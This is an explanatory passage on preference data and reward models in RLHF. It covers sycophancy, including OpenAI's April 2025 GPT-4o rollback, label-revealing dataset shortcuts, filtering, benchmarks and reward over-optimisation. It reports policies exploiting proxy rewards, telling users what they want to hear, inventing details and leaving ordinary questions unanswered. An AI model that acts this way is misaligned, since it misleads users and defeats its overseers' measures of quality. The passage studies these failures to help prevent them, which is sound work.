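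Suppose a parent writes, "I've always told my daughter that the sky reflects the sea. How should I explain it properly?" Response D now agrees with the parent, and A contradicts them. If people sometimes prefer agreeable responses to accurate ones, the reward model learns to score D too high. The tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response won in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. A more helpful correction usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer won about 45% of the time.

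OpenAI encountered the problem in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour more agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift.

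The ratings were not the only possible cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating their effects. Thumbs ratings also aren't preference pairs, because the user judges a single response, but both kinds of feedback depend on what pleases the person judging. OpenAI's standard evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had given good results, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and asking users which model they like can miss it, as the ratings can, because both measure what pleases users.

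### When the construction of a dataset reveals the label

Some biases come from how developers build the pairs rather than from anyone's preferences. Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset of over 55,000 pairs, uses working programs as the chosen responses and inserts bugs to make the rejected ones. Only the chosen programs have comments explaining the code, so a reward model can predict the label from the presence of comments alone.

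In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found many pairs in this dataset where the two programs do the same thing and only the comments differ. A reward model can't learn about bugs from such pairs, but it could learn to judge code by its comments. As with pairs that compare expert answers with model answers, a test on held-out pairs would not reveal this shortcut, and a policy could exploit it by adding comments to broken code.

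Jian and colleagues discarded all pairs from one source, magpie_ultra, because of spurious correlations. In the Skywork team's test of 39 datasets, a reward model trained only on a public version of magpie-ultra averaged 55.5 across seven benchmarks, the second-lowest result, while the model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. A low score can have other causes, but we would expect one if the model had learned a correlation that doesn't hold in other data.

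One check that takes little compute is to train a small classifier on the responses without their prompts, or only on features such as length and the number of comments. If it predicts the labels almost as well as a full reward model does, the labels probably depend on something superficial. The solution is to remove the correlation between that feature and the labels, for example by adding comments to half of the rejected programs.

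### Identical and contradictory pairs

Filtering usually starts with pairs whose two responses are identical. The reward model gives both responses the same score whatever its weights are, so training on the pair doesn't change the weights. These pairs waste computing power but do no other harm. If the same two responses appear twice with opposite labels, training pulls their scores together, as it would for a tie. That is the right result if people are evenly split, but not if one of the labels is a mistake.

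Near-identical pairs are more common. The Skywork annotators often found pairs in which both responses to a vague request asked for clarification in slightly different words. The team discarded a pair when the annotators couldn't decide which response was better.

Duplicates also appear when developers combine datasets. TuluDPO, the preference data behind the Tulu 3 models, already contains much of UltraFeedback, so adding UltraFeedback would give the shared prompts extra weight. For each repeated prompt, Djuhera and colleagues kept only the pair whose chosen response had the highest reward-model score. This discards information, since the two datasets can have different responses to the same prompt, but the team judged the differences to be mostly stylistic.

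### Checking the order with another reward model

Djuhera and colleagues looked for wrong labels in five public datasets by scoring both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but in a larger share of pairs in Code-Preference-Pairs. The team suggests that bugs are easier to recognise than subtle differences in prose, though comments in the code may also have helped.

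The team then removed the pairs on which FsfairX disagreed with the label and trained two models with DPO, one from Llama 3.1 8B and one from Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows their average scores on 14 benchmarks before and after this filtering.

| Dataset | Size | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 → 54.9 | 59.6 → 60.5 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 → 53.0 | 58.5 → 59.1 |
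| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 → 52.9 | 58.4 → 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 → 51.4 | 57.0 → 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 → 50.6 | 58.1 → 58.8 |

All ten averages rose by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, even though the models trained on fewer pairs. Each gain is small, but gains in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. All the tests used DPO, so they don't show whether the same filter would produce a better reward model.

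### Filtering by margin

Developers can go further and keep only the pairs with a large score difference, since these should have the clearest labels. Djuhera and colleagues tested this on the single-turn part of HelpSteer3-Preference. Keeping only pairs above the 60th percentile of score differences lowered the average benchmark score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every correctly ordered pair, however small the difference, raised it by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively.

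The comparison is somewhat biased against filtering by margin, because the stricter filter also left much less data. But there is good reason to expect the result, since pairs with large margins are mostly easy ones, from which the model has little left to learn. Close pairs contain more mistakes but also the distinctions the model still has to learn.

### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues combined several filters to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from five existing ones. A language model first rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and classified it by type of task.

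1. They kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was not very easy and with a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one.
2. From these they removed the quarter with the lowest-scoring chosen responses in each dataset. For the code dataset they removed the lowest 80%, to keep code from dominating the mixture.
3. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added 17,000 pairs on maths and code, and then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, because the filters had removed too many of these.

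The final UltraMix dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, which supplied 81% of them. The Llama model averaged 56.0 when trained on UltraMix and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, and the Qwen model averaged 62.1 and 59.6 respectively. Six other models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher with UltraMix than with TuluDPO.

The order filter accounts for part of this gain. On TuluDPO alone, it produced nearly half of the Llama gain and more than a third of the Qwen gain. But when the team applied only this filter to the combined datasets, Llama and Qwen scored 51.7 and 57.8, lower than with unfiltered TuluDPO. A mixture of five datasets therefore also needs a sensible balance of tasks, which correct labels don't provide.

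Adding the last 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, raised the Llama average by 0.7 points and improved 13 of the 14 benchmarks. The team takes this as evidence that instruction-following data help with many tasks. The result deserves some suspicion because the team did not repeat the training runs and chose what to add after seeing the scores of the earlier mixtures.

### Human review in Skywork-Reward-V2

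The Skywork team found that more public data alone did not improve its reward models. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to its starting set made almost no difference. Combining all the public datasets it tested gave a score of 68.9, slightly below the score from the best single dataset.

It therefore relied on pairs verified by hand. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

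How they worked affected the result a great deal. In one experiment, a reward model started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score after training on their pairs |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

The team used a different set of pairs for each row, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be noise. The last gain is too large to be noise. Annotators who can look up a fact correct errors that a second, equally uninformed person would miss.

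When the team filtered the pairs using only a reward model and language-model judges, the average score rose from 71.0 to 74.2 over eight rounds. With human-verified labels guiding the judges, it reached 79.0. Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back raised it to 83.0, which suggests that many of those pairs had been labeled backwards. In a later run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

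These scores come from benchmarks that mostly contain clear cases, as the team observed when it read through several test sets. Its annotators also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs. The method is therefore good at removing errors, but its scores are weaker evidence of how the models handle questions on which people reasonably differ.

### Errors, or disagreement with the filter

When a reward model disagrees with a label, either one may be wrong. Suppose that 8% of labels are wrong and that the reward model misjudges 20% of pairs, independently of the labeling errors. It will then agree with about 75% of the labels, in line with what Djuhera and colleagues found, but only about a quarter of the labels it disagrees with will be wrong. Agreement could also be 75% in a dataset with no label errors, if the reward model were right on 75% of pairs.

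Filtering would still help in this example, because it reduces the share of wrong labels from 8% to about 2%. But most of the discarded pairs were correctly labeled, and they were the ones the reward model could have learned from.

The Skywork team measured this directly by asking people about pairs whose labels various reward models had confirmed or contradicted. The table shows how often people agreed with the original label.

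| Reward model used as the filter | Labels it confirmed | Labels it contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 8B | 69% | 43% |
| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 72% | 39% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 40% |
| Best model from the human-guided rounds | 78% | 21% |
| Model trained only on human-verified pairs | 84% | 12% |
| The last two together | 86% | 8% |

With an ordinary reward model as the filter, about four in ten of the contradicted labels were right, so such a filter removes many correct labels along with the errors. Using two ordinary models together did not help, presumably because they made similar mistakes. With the last combination, people rejected 92% of the contradicted labels, so a filter based on verified labels mostly finds errors. The team doesn't say how many pairs it checked, and the people who judged them may have followed the same guidelines as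 those who labelled the training data.

Djuhera and colleagues did not run such a test. Their checking model was also not fully independent of the data it checked, because its training data included UltraFeedback, which is one of the five datasets and a source of TuluDPO. They compared it with a Skywork model on two datasets and found similar distributions of score differences, but that doesn't show that the two models flag the same pairs. Their benchmark gains are good evidence that the filter is useful, but weak evidence that 20–30% of the labels in popular datasets are wrong.

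This kind of check cannot find a bias that the filter shares with the labels. If the reward model used as a filter and the label both favour the longer response, the pair stays in the dataset. A developer can look for such pairs by comparing the filter's decisions with those of people who have time to check the facts, particularly where the chosen response is longer, better formatted or more agreeable than the rejected one.

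## Whether an accurate reward model produces a better policy

Developers filter preference pairs to make the reward model more accurate, but their final goal is a better policy. A very inaccurate reward model produces a bad policy. Once the reward model is reasonably accurate, however, a higher benchmark score often doesn't lead to a better policy after reinforcement learning. How accurately the reward model scores the policy's own responses, and how far apart those scores are, can then matter more.

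### How developers test reward models

The simplest test is accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. A reward model can do well on it by learning the labellers' habits or a flaw in how the pairs were constructed. Testing on pairs judged by new labellers rules out some of these shortcuts. When Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so the reward model had mostly learned preferences that the two groups shared. But the new labellers judged the same kinds of responses, so the test doesn't show how accurate the reward model is on unfamiliar kinds.

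A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses that anyone can use to test a reward model. It allows comparisons between reward models from different projects, but its responses usually come from models other than the policy a developer wants to train.

In best-of-N selection, the reward model picks the best of several responses from a fixed language model, and developers check how good its picks are. In full reinforcement learning, training changes the policy to raise its score, and the policy may end up writing responses unlike any in the other tests. The size of the gaps between scores also affects reinforcement learning, whereas best-of-N uses only their order. Full reinforcement learning is the most relevant test and the most expensive, and a poor result may be due to a bad learning rate or KL penalty instead of the reward model.

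### RewardBench 2

Many older benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests developers run on finished policies, so a good score on both may partly reflect familiar questions. RewardBench 2, published by Malik and colleagues in June 2025, takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The table gives published scores for the highest-scoring reward model and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model acting as a judge. Newer models may score higher.

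| Category | Prompts | Wrong responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Break a rule that a program can check | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Reach the wrong answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Mostly comply with a request they should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | Answer a slightly different prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
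| Ties | 102 | Are wrong where several answers are right | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Outside the ties category, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones. This is harder than judging a pair. If a model orders 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it picks the right response out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³). Leading models on the original RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on the new one.

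Some of the factual errors in the wrong responses are ones that models made unprompted, and others are subtle errors that models inserted on request. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect. When a prompt gives a precise instruction, all four responses come from the same model, so that the one that follows it isn't also better written.

In the ties category, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the model scores red 3.0, green 1.0 and brown 0.5. The order is correct, but a policy would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

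### Predicting best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, using prompts from seven benchmarks. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, and factuality was the most predictive category. This correlation applies to a checkpoint that often gives wrong answers. When the team tried stronger models as the source of responses, too many of the 16 responses to a prompt were correct for the choice to matter much.

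For reinforcement learning, the team trained the same SFT checkpoint with PPO, using 17 reward models. The checkpoint averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training, and Tulu's own DPO version averaged 60.3. The last two columns of the table average different sets of tasks, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
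|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu checkpoints, with Tulu pairs in the training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From the Tulu SFT checkpoint, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From the Tulu SFT checkpoint, with Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

RewardBench 2 does identify terrible reward models, but its scores did not predict which of the nine models in the first row would produce better policies. Those models' scores differ by 19 points, while the resulting policies' scores differ by 1.2. The best policy came from the second-lowest-scoring reward model. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models.

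The Llama Instruct reward models scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, yet PPO with them improved the policy by 2.3 points at most. Two comparisons isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, because the reward models in each were trained on the same pairs, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. With the Tulu and Skywork pairs combined, PPO reached 60.4 with a reward model trained from the Tulu SFT checkpoint, and 54.5 and 55.8 with two trained from Llama Instruct. With the Tulu pairs alone, PPO reached 59.5 and 60.3 with reward models from the Tulu checkpoint, and 56.4 with one from Llama Instruct. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

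A mismatch in prompts also hurt the policy. The reward models in the last row came from the same checkpoint as the policy but had not been trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model.

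### Reward models from another model family

The Tulu and Llama Instruct checkpoints share a pretrained model, so these results are not a test of different model families. The team used only reward models with the policy's tokeniser, because mixing tokenisers complicates PPO.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, each with a reward model from its own family and, separately, with one from the other family. All the reward models learned from the same pool of preference pairs, to which three model families had contributed equally. The Qwen reward model was better with equal data, so they trained it on only 3,000 pairs, and both reward models then reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. Two larger reward models stood in for human judgement. Researchers call such a stand-in the gold reward model, and they call the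 reward model used to train the policy the proxy.

The team measured what share of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. If the proxy score rises by one standard deviation and the gold score by 0.6 standard deviations, the share is 0.4.

| Policy | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The policy's family mattered, probably because the weaker Llama policy had less real quality to gain, but the reward model's family made hardly any difference. Among policies that had moved equally far from their SFT models, the same-family and cross-family shares differed by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.101. Reward models scored their own family's responses about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but this difference did not grow during training.

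It is unclear why one study found a large penalty for a mismatch and the other found none. The reward models in the Qwen and Llama experiment had all trained on responses from both families, which might explain why a mismatch did no harm there. But the Llama Instruct reward models did badly even though they trained on Tulu's preference data, which include responses from the Tulu SFT model. The choice of algorithm may explain part of the difference. PPO needs a value function, which OpenAI initialized from the reward model for InstructGPT. If Malik and colleagues did the same, a value function that started from a different checkpoint than the policy could have disrupted training even when the reward model's scores were good. Wang and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt and needs no value function. Neither study tested this explanation.

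The Qwen and Llama reward models were equally accurate, but the policies trained with them behaved very differently. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% and 30% for the two trained with the Llama one. But the Llama-trained policies also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look the answer up. Before reinforcement learning, these two policies had left 10% and 21% unanswered. The prompts behind the preference pairs rarely contained false premises or questions without an answer, so accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor measure of how a reward model scores invented details.

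Other work also finds that the choice of benchmark matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. The paper also introduced CARE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

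*R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a generative reward model's verdicts only weakly predicts results after RLHF. A measure that also takes into account the reasons for the verdicts had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on HelpSteer3. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict did better on validation tests than those that don't, but often did worse in policy training.

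### Over-optimisation

A reward model can predict people's choices well on ordinary responses and still fail on the responses it encourages. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they trained summarisation policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved away from the SFT model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted that they would keep liking them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

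Asking people at every stage is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore had a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model label the pairs, trained smaller proxies on them, and tracked both scores as they optimised against the proxies. They measured the distance from the initial policy as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gain in gold reward followed

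$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, each with its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the early steps help, and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gains.

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward under best-of-N selection peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, with a gain of 1.25, and returns to its starting value at $d = 5$. By the formula for best-of-N divergence, reaching the peak would require about 1,400 responses per prompt. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would double both the value of $d$ at the peak and the gain there. In the reinforcement learning formula, the decline is more gradual because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$, but reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further.

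More preference data raised the gold reward that a policy could reach and reduced over-optimisation. Larger reward models also reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy, so in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

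Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 and found that the gold reward levelled off instead of falling. In one run with a Qwen policy and reward model, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. Across all runs, it ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and the drop was somewhat larger in a run with a weaker penalty. Training on more pairs again helped when the reward models chose the best of 64 responses. The share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000.

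In other settings, the gold score still rises and then falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on rubric rewards for medical questions and evaluated on a harder medical test. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These rewards came from rubrics, so the pattern isn't specific to reward models trained on preference pairs.

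Not every error in a reward model makes the policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward, which leaves best-of-N selection unchanged. Errors do harm when they favour responses that the optimisation can find.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a different problem, which can occur even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Suppose that the policy writes the four sky responses equally often, and compare two reward models:

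| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −10 |
| Bunched | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −10 |

Both reward models rank the responses correctly. But a basic policy gradient algorithm raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score for that prompt. A scores 0.8 above the average under the first reward model and 0.015 above it under the second, so the update toward A is about 53 times smaller under the second. Putting both reward models on the same overall scale wouldn't help, because the second one's scores differ mainly between real answers and gibberish, which this policy never writes.

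The quantity that matters is the reward variance for the policy $\pi$:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\big]$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy. In the example, it is 0.365 for the spread-out reward model and 0.000125 for the bunched one.

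Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial policy's average reward variance over the training prompts. A thousandfold smaller variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and cannot grow quickly, so the policy barely changes.

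In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable weight, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to score a single excellent response much higher than all the others. The proof shows that such cases are possible but doesn't show that they are typical. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters.

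The best reward model depends on the initial policy, because the variance depends on the policy's responses. A reward model that separates true explanations of the sky from false ones but ignores tone provides a strong training signal for an SFT model that often writes D. It provides almost none for a policy that writes only true explanations, because those all get nearly equal scores.

To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five proxy reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, replacing a different share of the dataset's response pairs with pairs from the initial policy for each, from none to all. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but with smaller differences between their rewards.

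| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

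The compressed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward improved the policy more slowly than training on one of its imperfect copies. Accuracy still matters in a long run, because the gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the policy's true reward can then start to fall.

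After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative figure doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because the calculation covers only a handful of reward models, including the perfectly accurate one that the team had built to train the policy slowly.

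Another experiment used four public reward models and several initial policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that raised the true reward most varied with the initial policy. Rewards from the model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and rose the most during training, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

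The theory covers plain policy gradient. GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should partly compensate for scores that are close together. However, this would magnify any random errors in the scores along with the real differences.

### Fresh pairs and retraining

In the same table, replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs with fresh pairs from the policy raised the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses by 7.3 points and doubled the reward variance, but lowered accuracy on other models' responses by 13.2 points. Replacing half of them raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 5.3 points, with almost no loss on other models' responses. This is a good reason to mix fresh pairs with older ones, especially since a policy's later responses may differ from its first ones.

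A single fresh batch also goes out of date as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the team trained a new reward model and then a new policy. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at the same KL divergences.

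Reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 pairs also prevented the collapse, as did those trained on a constant-size sample from all the rounds, so the improvement did not come only from having more pairs. Combining all the pairs worked best, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A fixed gold model did all the labelling, so better annotators can't explain the result, as they could in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. However, the later policies were still better than the earlier ones.

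The starting point for each new policy also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model every time was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, the new policy could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

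After a reward model is updated, the policy can quickly over-optimise it again. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updated a reward model during reinforcement learning with scores from an expert model. Each update made the reward model agree with the expert again, but the policy always over-optimised it within another 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust. Scores alone may therefore carry too little information for an update to have a lasting effect.

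New labels are not the only way to adapt a reward model to a changed policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the old pairs and give more weight to those that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

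Suppose training has raised the probability of sky response A from 10% to 40% and of B from 30% to 44%, while C has fallen from 20% to 9% and D from 40% to 7%. The pair A and B then gets a weight of 5.9, and the pair C and D gets 0.08. This weighting trains the reward model mainly to tell good explanations apart, and puts little emphasis on errors that the policy now makes less often.

The reweighting helps because a reward model cannot match human preferences perfectly everywhere. Ordinary training makes it fit the SFT model's responses best, and Ackermann and colleagues prove that even unlimited pairs from the SFT model would not correct this. They report that reweighting produced better policies than standard PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, without new labels. However, the ratio multiplies over every token, so for long responses a few pairs can dominate the training.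 The researchers describe ways to flatten the weights, which make training more stable but the correction less exact. Reweighting also can't train the reward model on behaviour missing from the old pairs, such as a new habit of praising the question, so someone still has to label new responses that show it.
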